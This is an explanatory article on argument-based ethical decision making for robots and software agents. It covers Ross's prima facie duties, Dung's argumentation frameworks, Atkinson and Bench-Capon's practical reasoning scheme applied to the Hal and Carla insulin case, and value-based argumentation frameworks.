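# Argument-based ethical decision making for agents

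## What argument-based ethical decision making is

Argument-based ethical decision making is a way for a robot or software agent to choose an action when every option is open to some ethical objection. The agent builds arguments for and against each action, works out which arguments defeat which, and acts on those that survive. The method combines ideas from moral philosophy and formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence. Moral philosophers have long described hard choices as conflicts between reasons. Since about 1990, argumentation researchers have developed ways to calculate which claims an agent can accept when its arguments conflict.

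*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a care robot brings a patient medication that would very likely help her, and she refuses it. The question is whether the robot should try to persuade her or respect her decision. The formal version has only two options, giving the medication or not giving it. Beneficence, or promoting her well-being, counts in favour of giving it, while autonomy, her right to decide for herself, counts against.

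Goals, values and norms are distinct, though people run them together in ordinary speech. The robot's goal is the state of affairs it is trying to bring about, which is that the patient has taken the medication. A value is something that people think matters and that an action can promote or demote. Giving the medication promotes the patient's health and demotes her autonomy. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action in given circumstances. A hospital might have the norm that staff do not medicate a patient who refuses. An ethical standard is anything against which one judges an action, whether a norm, a duty, a principle or a value. A goal has no moral authority of its own, since a robot instructed to finish its round by noon would have the same goal as one built to look after the patient's health. Norms also differ from values, since a rule that protects a patient's autonomy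 on most days may protect very little of it when she is delirious.

The arguments are also either practical or epistemic. The conclusion of a practical argument is that an action should or should not be done, as in "The robot should give the medication, because it would improve her health." The conclusion of an epistemic argument is a claim about the facts, as in "She has confused this drug with another one." An epistemic argument does not support or oppose an action by itself, but it can undermine the factual basis of a practical argument.

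### Three designs for an ethical agent

Argument is one way to make a machine respect ethical standards, and it takes more work than the alternatives. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) compares it with two others by asking what an engineer would build under each of the main families of ethical theory. Bench-Capon uses a deliberately minimal test of success, in which an agent counts as ethical if it behaves in a way that people would consider ethical in a human being. The ethical theory is the designer's, and the agent need not understand it.

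He ran the comparison on a scenario from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent either works, which builds up a store of food, or plays, which brings immediate pleasure. In winter an agent that played has no food and must ask a worker for some. The worker can hand over its surplus, or keep it for a feast and let the player die. A state transition diagram shows the possible situations, with an arrow for each combination of actions that leads from one situation to the next.

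The simplest design removes every action that a norm prohibits from the agent's options. To enforce an obligation, the designer removes every action except the obligatory one. Bench-Capon treats this as the engineering counterpart of deontology, the family of theories that judge an act by whether it conforms to rules, regardless of its consequences. Electronic institutions, which are regulated online environments such as automated auctions, work this way. Any agent may join, but the system offers it only legal moves. The design's main advantage is that the agent cannot break the norm, whatever errors it makes in its other reasoning. This design is enough for a small system whose situations the designer can list in advance.

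The guarantee becomes a liability in situations the designer did not list. Bench-Capon gives the example of a motorist who fails to swerve around a pedestrian because swerving would mean driving on the wrong side of the road. People do not accept that excuse from a driver, but an agent with the relevant arrow deleted could not consider swerving. Similarly, a care robot without the action "medicate a patient who refuses" would honour every refusal, including one caused by delirium.

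A designer can instead have the agent score every outcome and take the action with the highest score, as a consequentialist theory suggests. The agent needs an evaluation function to assign the scores and a search procedure to follow the arrows several steps ahead, allowing for what other agents may do. Chess programs have the same two parts. This design can handle problems far too large for a list of rules, and Bench-Capon thinks such an agent would quite probably identify consequences better than a human does. It can also accept a small loss on one standard for a large gain on another, which a list of prohibitions cannot do.

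The theory can fail when the agent's diagram leaves out a possible outcome. He gives the example of a grasshopper with a gun. An ant whose diagram omits the gun will calculate correctly, refuse to give the grasshopper food, and be shot. The philosopher John Horty proposed a version of the theory that doesn't require the agent to estimate probabilities: an action is right unless some alternative does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. This helps with uncertainty about which outcome will occur, but the agent still needs a complete list of the outcomes.

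Bench-Capon's arguing agent also starts from the diagram. It generates arguments for and against each action, raises objections to them, and resolves the conflicts by its ranking of values. He connects this design with virtue ethics because an agent's preferences reveal its virtues and vices. For example, an agent that puts its own minor pleasures above another's survival is selfish. The main advantage of the design is that the agent can use arguments from outside its diagram. If the grasshopper announces that she has a gun, the ant can add the argument "if I refuse, I will die", even though no designer had thought of guns. Similarly, agents that have agreed to take turns working can justify a summer of play without anyone redrawing the diagram.

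The other advantage is that a bad decision is easier to explain. Bench-Capon imagines a chess program that accepts a draw because it predicts that the opponent will play well, although its team needs a win and a draw is useless. If the program works by scoring, its decision can be explained only by its model, evaluation function and search. A program that used arguments would record the argument that the team needs to win, the objection that playing on loses against best play, and the preference that decided between them. A critic could then see immediately that the program had put its own playing record before the team.

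The arguing agent also has drawbacks, many of which Bench-Capon sets out himself. It depends on the same incomplete knowledge of consequences as the scoring agent. Because it is open to other agents' arguments, it is also exposed to their lies and threats. It must therefore decide whom to believe before it decides what to do, which requires judgements of probability and risk that may be unreliable. He concludes that each design suits a different kind of problem. Removing actions suits small, well-defined problems, scoring suits large ones that are still well defined, and arguing suits those that the designer cannot foresee in enough detail. He reached these conclusions by reasoning about one small invented scenario, without running the three agents against each other, and the virtue-based agent is his own proposal.

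The link between each mechanism and its ethical theory is also fairly loose. If a designer chooses prohibitions for their good effects, the agent behaves like a consequentialist agent, but the designer has weighed the consequences in advance. An agent can argue about ranked norms as readily as about values, so the argument-based design is not limited to virtue ethics.

### Prima facie duties

A closer philosophical model for the arguing agent is the theory W. D. Ross presented in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which he set between two simpler ones. Kant, as Ross reports him, held that duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth may not be broken to relieve distress, which resembles deleting actions. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, which resembles scoring outcomes.

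Ross tests these views on a case in which someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could, by breaking the promise, help the victims of a serious accident. Almost everyone thinks it right to stop and help. Moore would explain this by the greater good that helping produces. Ross explains it by two duties that both apply, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and holds that the second is more pressing in these circumstances. He calls such duties prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it the agent's actual duty unless a stronger duty overrode it.

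Ross's provisional list contains fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (the duty not to injure others). He later folds justice and self-improvement into the duty to produce good, which leaves five, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. Respect for a patient's autonomy is on neither list. The medication case takes it from biomedical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles alongside beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Ross did not claim his list was complete, so adding autonomy is consistent with his theory.

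One reason not to simply give each duty a score is Ross's view that a duty's force does not reduce to the good that performing it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example in which keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good and breaking it would produce 101 units for James. A pure maximiser must break the promise, but Ross holds that ordinary moral thinking requires a much larger difference before breaking it becomes right.

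An overridden duty still exists on this account. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a mere appearance, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. The friend is still waiting, and the promise still has moral weight. Similarly, a losing argument in formal argumentation remains in the record and can win if the argument that defeated it is itself defeated.

In Ross's theory, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he offers no general rules for judging how stringent each duty is. The agent studies the situation and forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)". John Rawls objected that without an account of how to weigh the principles, such a theory is "but half a conception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Ross had anticipated this kind of complaint four decades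 earlier. He answered that his rivals were no better off, since someone who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also relies on an opinion about which is the greater good. That answer may satisfy a person who has to decide, but a robot's designer needs a method of weighing duties that can be programmed, and much of the formal work on ethical argument tries to supply one.

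### Argumentation frameworks

Most of that work starts from a definition by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. He took his cue from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best: a claim is believable if someone can defend it against every counterargument. To make this exact he left out everything about an argument except what it attacks and what attacks it. An argumentation framework is a pair

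AF = (AR, attacks),

where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs of them. One can draw it as a directed graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow from each attacker to its target. The remaining definitions concern a set S of arguments that an agent might accept together.

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B.
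- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The first round collects the arguments that nothing attacks, the next adds those that the unattacked arguments defend, and so on.

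Dung proved that every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension. He also proved that the grounded extension lies inside every preferred extension, so an agent that accepts only grounded arguments is more cautious than one that accepts a preferred extension. Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension. The smallest example is a framework whose only argument attacks itself. Accepting that argument creates a conflict, and the empty set isn't stable either because a stable extension must attack every argument it leaves out.

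Take the medication case with two practical arguments.

- G: give it, because it would improve the patient's health.
- N: do not give it, because she has refused.

Arguments G and N recommend incompatible actions, so each attacks the other. Both are attacked, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The sets {G} and {N} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker, but {G, N} is not conflict-free. The preferred extensions are therefore {G} and {N}, and both are stable. Dung obtains the same pattern from a textbook puzzle in which one argument concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, since he is a Quaker, and another concludes that he is not, since he is a Republican.

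An agent can suspend judgement on a question like Nixon's pacifism, but the robot can't, because if it does nothing, the patient goes without the medication, which is the outcome N supports. A designer who reads an empty grounded extension as "take no action" has in effect decided for N, and should have a reason for doing so.

Now add a third argument, constructed here for illustration and absent from the case as Baldi and colleagues tell it.

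- M: her refusal rests on a mistake about the drug, because she believes that it contains something to which she is allergic, and it does not.

M is an epistemic argument. It attacks N, which relies on the refusal as a real expression of her will, and nothing attacks M. The calculation runs as follows:

F(∅) = {M}
F({M}) = {M, G}
F({M, G}) = {M, G}

M enters the grounded extension first because it has no attackers. G enters next because its only attacker is N, which M attacks. The grounded extension is therefore {M, G}. It is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, so "give it" is accepted under every rule. M's attack on N makes G acceptable without making G a better argument.

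Adding one more constructed argument undoes the result. Let K be the argument that a refusal deserves respect even when it rests on a mistake, and let K attack M. Nothing attacks K, so K is in the grounded extension. K does not attack G or N, so those two are deadlocked again. The grounded extension is {K} and the preferred extensions are {K, G} and {K, N}. Adding an argument can therefore remove a conclusion as well as add one, which logicians call nonmonotonicity.

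K also has some ethical force. Most people would say that the right response to a mistaken refusal is to explain the mistake and ask again, but the robot in this model cannot do so because its only options are to give the medication or not. Persuasion was one side of the original question, but the formal version of the case omits it, and no rule for selecting extensions can add it back.

Dung's framework also has a limit that matters for ethics, because attacks are all or nothing and do not add up. Five separate arguments for giving the medication have no more effect on N than one, whereas Ross's balance of rightness over wrongness is cumulative. Designers who want that behaviour have to add something to the framework, such as a ranking of values or numerical weights.

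### When an argument supports an ethical goal

An ethical goal is one that would serve some ethical standard if achieved. An argument justifies an action as a means to such a goal only if the action produces the claimed outcome, the outcome serves the standard, and the argument withstands counterarguments. For example, giving a patient medication to improve her health fails the first condition if she spits it out or the diagnosis is wrong. If the standard is beneficence, treatment that improves her test results may still fail the second condition if it only prolongs a condition she finds unbearable.

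Whether an argument survives depends on the rule of acceptance and on which other arguments are present. In the framework with only G and N, each argument belongs to some preferred extension but neither is in the grounded extension, so anyone who reports that "give it" survived has to say under which rule. G survives when M is present, but adding K, which the robot may not know, returns G to deadlock.

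This kind of framework does not represent the contents of arguments, so it cannot express whether the medication would work or whether its working would serve the patient. Someone has to decide by hand that M attacks N. In structured argumentation, each argument is a derivation, and the attacks follow from what the arguments contain.

ASPIC+ is one such system. It builds an argument as a chain of inferences from premises, using strict rules, which hold without exception, and defeasible rules, which hold only normally. An opponent can therefore attack a premise, a defeasible step, or the conclusion of a defeasible step. ASPIC+ also uses preferences among premises and rules to determine which attacks succeed as defeats.

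In assumption-based argumentation, only assumptions can be challenged, not the inference rules. Each assumption has a contrary. An argument uses the rules to deduce a conclusion from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

Baldi and colleagues encode the medication case in this second form, with two assumptions, "act beneficently" and "respect autonomy", and two facts, that the risk to the patient's health is high and that she refuses the medication. Under one rule, high risk and beneficence together imply giving the medication. Under another, refusal and autonomy together imply not giving it. Two further rules produce the conflict. Giving the medication to someone who refuses yields the contrary of "respect autonomy", and withholding it when the risk is high yields the contrary of "act beneficently". There are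 two stable extensions, one for each assumption, which matches the deadlock between G and N, but now the reader can see which rules and facts produce the attacks. Removing the patient's refusal from the facts removes the conflict, so a single extension contains both assumptions and giving the medication satisfies both.

The ethical principles in this encoding behave much like Ross's prima facie duties, a comparison Baldi and colleagues also make. Each principle holds by default and gives way only when the facts of the case bring another into conflict with it. Baldi and colleagues also consider it acceptable for the machine to stop at the two extensions. In their view, the system should untangle the conflict for a human and leave her to resolve it, though they also attach numbers to the facts as guidance. An agent that has to act with no one to consult needs a dependable way to find the arguments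 and then a way to choose between {G} and {N}.

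## Building the arguments for and against each action

In the medication case, a person supplied the arguments and attacks. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, at the University of Liverpool, developed a procedure that produces them from a description of the situation. The designer draws a diagram of the possible states and actions and marks the values that each change of state affects. The procedure then uses a fixed template to turn the diagram into reasons for acting, and a fixed list of questions to produce the objections.

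### Describing the situation

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the procedure to a case that the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie discussed. Hal and Carla are diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he takes some soon. Carla keeps insulin in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter, and she will need it later. Coleman argued that Hal may take it but should compensate her. Christie thought that Hal may take it even if he cannot pay, because no one should die of poverty, and concluded that Hal has no obligation to pay even when he can.

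The diagram is an action-based alternating transition system, a structure that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek used to model game-like situations with several agents. With values added, it has these parts:

- Q is a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state.
- Ag is the set of agents, and each agent i has its own set of actions, Acᵢ.
- J is the set of joint actions, each of which contains one action for every agent.
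- ρ gives, for each action, the states in which an agent can perform it.
- τ(q, j) is the state that follows when the agents perform joint action j in state q.
- Φ is the set of basic propositions, and π(q) contains the ones that are true in q.
- V is the set of values, and δ(q, q′, v) is +, − or =, depending on whether the change from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it as it was.

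The system uses joint actions because one agent's choice rarely determines the outcome alone. After Hal takes the insulin, for example, the outcome depends partly on whether Carla replaces it. The labels apply to changes between states, not to the states themselves, so Carla's lack of money demotes nothing if she had none to begin with.

In the insulin case, a state records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Anyone with insulin is alive, which leaves six possible combinations per person and 36 for the pair. Hal can take the insulin, compensate Carla or do nothing, while Carla can buy more insulin or do nothing. The two values, life and freedom, apply to Hal and Carla separately. A person's death demotes the value of life for that person, and running out of money demotes their freedom, meaning their ability to act in the situation.

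The four possible starting states differ in who has money. The table gives the final state of each course of events and the value that its last step demotes. If Hal takes the insulin, the system first moves to q4, q6, q8 or q10, and that first step demotes nothing.

| Start | Who has money | Neither acts | Hal takes it, then neither acts | Hal takes it, then Carla buys more | Hal takes it, then compensates her |
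|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | Neither | q5: Hal's life | q12: Carla's life | Impossible | Impossible |
| q1 | Carla | q7: Hal's life | q13: Carla's life | q14: Carla's freedom | Impossible |
| q2 | Hal | q9: Hal's life | q15: Carla's life | Impossible | q14: Hal's freedom |
| q3 | Both | q11: Hal's life | q18: Carla's life | q17: Carla's freedom | q16: Hal's freedom |

### From the diagram to reasons for acting

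Atkinson and Bench-Capon read arguments off the diagram with a practical reasoning scheme, which extends an earlier one by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. Its positive form is:

In circumstances R, the agent should do A, to reach circumstances S, which realise goal G and so promote value V.

The negative form gives a reason to prevent something:

In circumstances R, the agent should do A, to avoid circumstances S, which would realise G and so demote value V.

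S is the whole resulting situation, G is the part that matters to the agent, and V is the reason it matters. In the negative form, G is an outcome to avoid, though it is still called a goal. In all four starting states Hal dies if nobody acts, so the negative form gives the argument that he should take the insulin to avoid dying.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, restated the scheme as a condition that a program can test. In state q, agent i has a positive argument for its action α if there is a joint action j containing α such that:

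τ(q, j) = q′,
some proposition p is in π(q′) but not in π(q), and
δ(q, q′, v) = + for some value v that the agent holds.

A program can list the arguments by going through the transitions one at a time. Negative labels need some care, because an agent can only refrain from one action by performing another. Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, built a program that first looks for an action with a positive reason that survives the objections. If it finds none, it tries to limit the damage, and first considers the action that demotes the agent's least important value.

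### Critical questions

An argument built from the scheme is presumptive, meaning it stands until someone raises a good objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that can produce such an objection, and these fall into six groups. Suppose Hal has money and argues that he should take the insulin and leave Carla to buy more, because she will stay alive and he will keep his money. Each group of questions can produce an attack on this argument.

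- On the facts, an objector can ask whether the stated circumstances hold, or could hold. One attack is that Carla has no money.
- On the effect of the action, she can ask whether the action is possible, whether it leads to the stated result, and whether that result is possible. The shops may be shut, so that Carla can't buy anything.
- On the goal, she can ask whether the result would achieve it and whether anything could. The new insulin may reach Carla too late to keep her alive.
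- On the value, she can ask whether the goal really promotes it, whether it is a legitimate value, and whether the action has side effects on this value or others. Buying insulin would use up Carla's money and so demote her freedom.
- On alternatives, she can ask whether another action would bring about the same result, goal or value, and whether this action rules out one that would promote something else. Hal could pay for the new insulin himself.
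- On other people, she can ask whether they will play their part. Carla may not buy the insulin.

The 2007 paper gives each question a formal test. For example, the objection that the action doesn't have its stated result succeeds if τ(q, j) is not q′. An objection about a side effect on another value w succeeds if δ(q, q′, w) = −. An objection about other people applies if the agent could do its part and still end up in a different state because someone else acted differently.

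"Carla has no money" is an epistemic argument, while "Hal should pay" is a practical argument associated with a value. An agent can use its ranking of values to decide whether Hal should pay, but not whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore assign factual claims the value "truth", which every agent must rank highest.

An objection that another person might make an unhelpful choice is too easy to raise if the choice only has to be possible. In *Taking the Long View*, a 2014 revision of the scheme, Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore require the objector to show that the other person's own values give her a reason to make that choice. The program Chorley and colleagues built uses similar reasoning. They ran it with a selfish Hal and a selfish Carla, who both had money. After Hal took the insulin, both waited because each preferred not to spend money. Carla bought more insulin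 only when her health became critical.

### The arguments in the insulin case

Atkinson and Bench-Capon find thirteen arguments in the case. Eight are practical.

| Argument | Claim | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, or he will die | Hal's life | None |
| A2 | Hal should not take it, because Carla has no money and would die | Carla's life | A1 |
| A3 | Hal should take it and compensate Carla | Carla's life and freedom | A2, A5 |
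| A5 | Hal should take it and Carla should buy more | Carla's life, Hal's freedom | A2, A3 |
| A7 | Carla should not buy more, because it would use up her money | Carla's freedom | A5 |
| A11 | Hal has no money and Carla has some, so he should not take it and leave her to pay | Carla's freedom | A1 |
| A12 | Hal should take it without compensating her, to keep his money | Hal's freedom | A3 |
| A13 | Hal has no money, so he should take it and Carla should buy more | Carla's life | A2 |

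The paper lists A5 as the target of A12, apparently by mistake, since A12 opposes compensation and the evaluation treats it as an attack on A3. The other five arguments are factual. A4 is the claim that Carla has money, and A6 is the claim that she has none. A9 and A10 are the same claims about Hal, and A8 is the claim that Hal can't compensate anyone without money. These facts determine which practical arguments apply in a given starting state. For example, A6 is true in q0, and it defeats both A5 and A13 because Carla can't buy insulin without money.

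The agent's ranking of the values determines whether the remaining attacks succeed. An attack fails if the agent ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that person's freedom. They distinguish prudence from morality by whose interests come first. Prudence puts the agent's interests first, so a prudent Hal takes the insulin and pays nothing. A prudent Carla thinks Hal should take it only if he compensates her.

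Morality, on their account, ignores whose life or freedom is at stake:

(Hal's life = Carla's life) > (Hal's freedom = Carla's freedom)

Their reason is that someone who considers the case in the abstract does not know whether they would be Hal or Carla. Under this ranking, Hal should take the insulin in every starting state except q0. He must compensate Carla in q2, where she would otherwise die. State q3 has two preferred extensions, one in which Hal pays and one in which Carla does, so either is morally correct.

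These verdicts assume that Hal knows all the facts, but he knows only whether he has money. If he has some, he is in q2 or q3, and taking the insulin and compensating Carla is acceptable in both. If he has none, he is in q0 or q1, and no choice is sure to be correct, because taking the insulin is wrong in q0 and letting himself die is a pointless sacrifice in q1. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking the insulin "morally excusable" in this situation, since demanding that he refrain in q1 would rank Carla's money above his life.

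They also grade actions that the moral ranking leaves open. An action is excusable if it follows from ranking life above freedom and, within each value, putting oneself before the other person. It is praiseworthy if it follows from the same ranking but puts the other person first. If the agent can justify an action only by putting all its own interests first, the action is prudent but not morally permissible.

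The verdict in q0 also depends on the direction of one attack. A2 attacks A1, but A1 attacks nothing, so A2 wins when the two lives rank equally. If A1 attacked A2 in return, there would be two preferred extensions, as in the medication case. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept elsewhere that the two outcomes are equally bad, saying that a legislator who treats citizens equally would be indifferent between the two deaths. The verdict against taking the insulin therefore comes from how they constructed the attacks, and their moral ranking alone does not support it.

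### Later consequences

In the 2007 formal scheme, an argument can include only what happens at the next step. This is a serious limitation in q0, because taking the insulin leads first to q4, where Carla is still alive, and she dies one step later. A program that applied the 2007 definitions exactly would therefore produce A1 but not A2. The thirteen arguments include A2 only because Atkinson and Bench-Capon worked semi-formally and looked further ahead.

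*Taking the Long View* removes the limitation by listing twelve reasons for or against an action. Some concern the next state, where an action can achieve, maintain, remove or avoid a condition. Others concern later states. An action ensures a condition if it will hold on every path that follows, and prevents it if it will hold on none. An action enables a condition that the agent could achieve one step later, and risks losing one that could disappear one step later. An action can also promote a value regardless of the state it leads to, as fishing does for someone who enjoys it.

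Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a chess player who can force a draw at once, play a safe move or play an adventurous one. If he considers only the next position, the safe move seems a waste of time. Looking one move further, he sees that it keeps the draw available and wins if his opponent makes a mistake. The adventurous move also offers a chance to win, but he could lose.

For Hal, the new list separates two cases that A2 treats as one. In q0, taking the insulin ensures Carla's death, because neither of them can afford to replace it. In q2, it only risks her death, because Hal has the money to compensate her. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a risk is a weaker reason than a certainty, which could help when both sides of a conflict appeal to the same value, but they leave the comparison of strengths to future work.

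### Connecting goals to values

The 2007 version also restricts a goal to a particular combination of basic propositions, so there is only one way to satisfy it and nothing to argue about once the state is known. The labels are equally hard to dispute because the designer gives no reason for them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon address both problems in their 2016 revision, *States, goals and values*. They distinguish three answers a thirsty customer might give when asked what he wants: to be happier, to quench his thirst, or a pint of lager. Happiness is a value, which he always has. Quenching his thirst is a goal that serves that value today, and lager is one of several ways to achieve the goal.

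The revision adds a set of definitions, Θ, and a set of rules, Δ. The definitions build goals out of basic propositions, as in "a crash occurs if both trains are in the tunnel". The rules replace the hand-written labels by deriving value changes from goals. A rule for a goal γ that promotes value v when the agent achieves it has this form:

affects(v, q, q′, +) if γ is false in q and true in q′

Similar rules cover cases in which the agent ends, maintains or avoids a condition. In the insulin case, one rule would generate all four labels for Carla's death. This rule says that a change demotes Carla's life if she is alive before it and dead after it.

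Each agent can have its own rules, so people who share values can still disagree about what promotes them. Mary and Jane are each offered a better job in Australia, away from their partners. Both value happiness, but Jane's rule is that success promotes it, and Mary's is that living in the same country as her partner does. Jane therefore has an argument for going and Mary has one for staying, even if they rank their values identically. Each can now challenge the other's rule, whereas in the earlier version they would only have had different labels. If they come to accept both rules, the move both promotes and demotes happiness, so they need a priority between the rules. One suggested basis for this priority is loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about losses than gains.

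Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, instead derive goals from minimum levels of the values. Each option promotes each value to a degree of at least 0 and less than 1. An abstract goal is a set of minimum levels, such as enough happiness and enough frugality. A material goal is any available action that meets all of them, and the practical goal is the one the agent adopts. In their example, a thirsty man can drink nothing, one lager or two. Drinking nothing leaves him too unhappy and two lagers cost too much, so one lager becomes his goal. He can assess an unfamiliar drink the same way, even if no one has already listed it as a goal.

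An agent can also maximise one value while keeping the others above their minimums. Zurek and Mokkas illustrate this with smart glasses that must upload a photograph securely, at adequate quality and speed. Two combinations of settings meet the minimums and tie for the highest security, 0.999, so there is an argument for adopting each. To break the tie, the device combines each option's weighted degrees using the formula a + b − ab, applied repeatedly if there are more than two values. It chooses the option with the faster network.

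In this model, arguments conflict only when they recommend different actions. Zurek and Mokkas leave out critical questions because they are designing a mechanism for devices rather than a model of human reasoning. As a result, an objector has no argument for disputing a degree of promotion. A minimum can also be impossible to meet. If Hal required a minimum level for both lives, no action in q0 would satisfy it and he would have no practical goal.

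Researchers are still working out how values, goals and actions relate. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) expresses actions through propositions derived from an agent's value profile. *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict* (Morgan and Wyner, 2026) offers a logical account of how values help create goals.

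### Missing arguments

All these methods can produce only the arguments that the designer's model has the material for. The insulin case shows how little it takes to lose one. In q0 neither Hal nor Carla has money, and the argument for taking the insulin faces one serious objection. With both lives ranked equally, the calculation is:

Suppose Hal needs insulin and must decide whether to take Carla's. The argument for taking it (A1) is that Hal will die if he does not. The argument against taking it (A2) is that Carla will die if he does. A2 defeats A1, so Hal should not take the insulin.

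Now delete the label on the change from q4 to q12, which records that this change demotes Carla's life. The scheme no longer produces A2:

A1: take it, or Hal will die
Nothing defeats A1, so Hal should take it.

The diagram still shows that Carla is alive in q4 and dead in q12. Hal can still predict her death, but he has no argument that it matters. Ranking her life above his, or giving it a very large weight, does not help because none of the remaining objections to taking the insulin are based on her life. The formal rules for accepting arguments can't help either, since they only select from existing arguments.

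The critical questions do not expose the gap. When the program tests for a side effect on Carla's life, it finds no negative label and concludes that there is no side effect. In the 2016 revision, a change is neutral unless a rule specifies otherwise, and *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) leaves a transition unlabelled if it is irrelevant to the agent's values. Neither system can distinguish a harm the designer forgot from no harm. Deriving the labels from rules makes it harder to omit just one, but forgetting the rule for Carla's life would remove all four. Hal would then have no duty to compensate her in q2 either, since that duty existed only to keep her alive.

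A missing fact can also create arguments that should not exist. In the simple model of the insulin case, Hal appears able to buy insulin, although he cannot in the story, and Carla could die before she had time to spend the compensation. To prevent these errors, Chorley and colleagues added a fact for whether the shops are open and let health and money vary by degree. This raised the number of states from 36 to 256.

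Leaving out an agent can make a dilemma look inescapable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a second simulation that added the State, which could supply insulin and fine anyone who took it without paying compensation. When the State ranked its citizens' lives above its own resources, nobody had to die, even if neither Hal nor Carla had money. With the State present, Carla stopped buying insulin because she could rely on the State, and Hal compensated her only if he put her interests before his own. A designer can also leave out people who are affected but take no action. If Carla shared her insulin with a son missing from the model, his death would not appear in any of the model's states, so no argument could be based on it.

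An argument missing from an agent's model has to come from someone with a different model. Atkinson and Bench-Capon classify eight of the seventeen questions as challenges to how an agent has described the problem, and an agent can raise them only by comparing that description with another. In their example, one agent recognises three basic propositions and another recognises only two, so the second can object that the third proposition does not belong in the problem. Such a challenge shows that the two models differ but not which is better, and the fuller model may be the one challenged. Carla could point out that her death matters, but in the case as described Hal decides without consulting her.

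## Settling conflicts by ranking values, and deciding when to break a norm

An agent may build all its arguments and still be unable to choose, as the care robot is between giving the medication (G) and withholding it (N). Ranking the values involved can settle the conflict. The verdicts on Hal and Carla relied on such a ranking, using the value-based argumentation framework that Bench-Capon introduced in 2003.

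### Value-based argumentation frameworks

The idea comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who observed that people can disagree about a decision without anyone making a mistake in logic. Each side may have a sound argument, and the listeners choose between them according to what they care about. Bench-Capon therefore models an audience as a value order, and adds values to Dung's framework. For an audience a, the framework is

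⟨Args, Att, V, val, >ₐ⟩,

where Args and Att are Dung's arguments and attacks, V is the set of values, val(X) is the value that argument X promotes, and >ₐ is the audience's value order. Argument Y defeats argument Z for audience a if

(Y, Z) ∈ Att and it is not the case that val(Z) >ₐ val(Y).

An attack between arguments of equal rank therefore succeeds. The agent discards the failed attacks and applies Dung's rules to the rest.

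In the medication case, G promotes beneficence and N promotes autonomy. The two possible orders give opposite results.

| Value order | Attack that fails | Preferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence > autonomy | N on G | {G} |
| Autonomy > beneficence | G on N | {N} |

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable to every audience, meaning it is in every preferred extension under every value order. An argument is subjectively acceptable if it is acceptable to some audience, meaning it is in at least one preferred extension under at least one order. G and N are subjectively but not objectively acceptable.

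This changes when we add argument M, that the patient's refusal rests on a mistake about the drug. M is a factual claim, so it carries the top-ranked value, truth. Even for an audience that ranks autonomy above beneficence, M defeats N, and the preferred extension is {M, G}. Giving the medication is now acceptable to every audience, so people who disagree about autonomy and beneficence can agree on what the robot should do.

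The result is less reassuring once we add K, the argument that a refusal deserves respect even when it rests on a mistake. K promotes autonomy and attacks M, but the attack fails because truth ranks higher. The robot would therefore medicate the patient even for an audience that ranked autonomy above every value except truth. The encoding is at fault. Under K, the patient is mistaken but her mistake does not cancel her refusal, and a framework in which arguments can attack only other arguments cannot express that directly.

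Bench-Capon proved that a given value order yields exactly one non-empty preferred extension, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Two arguments that both appeal to saving a life can form such a cycle, and ranking values cannot decide between them. A ranking also ignores how much of each value is at stake. An audience that puts autonomy first gets {N} whether refusing the drug will give the patient a headache or kill her.

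### How norms arise from values

An agent could work through its values for every decision, but people mostly follow norms. Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London, use an idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare to explain how norms relate to values. Someone who has thought hard about a moral problem stores the conclusion as a fairly simple principle and applies it to similar cases without repeating the reasoning.

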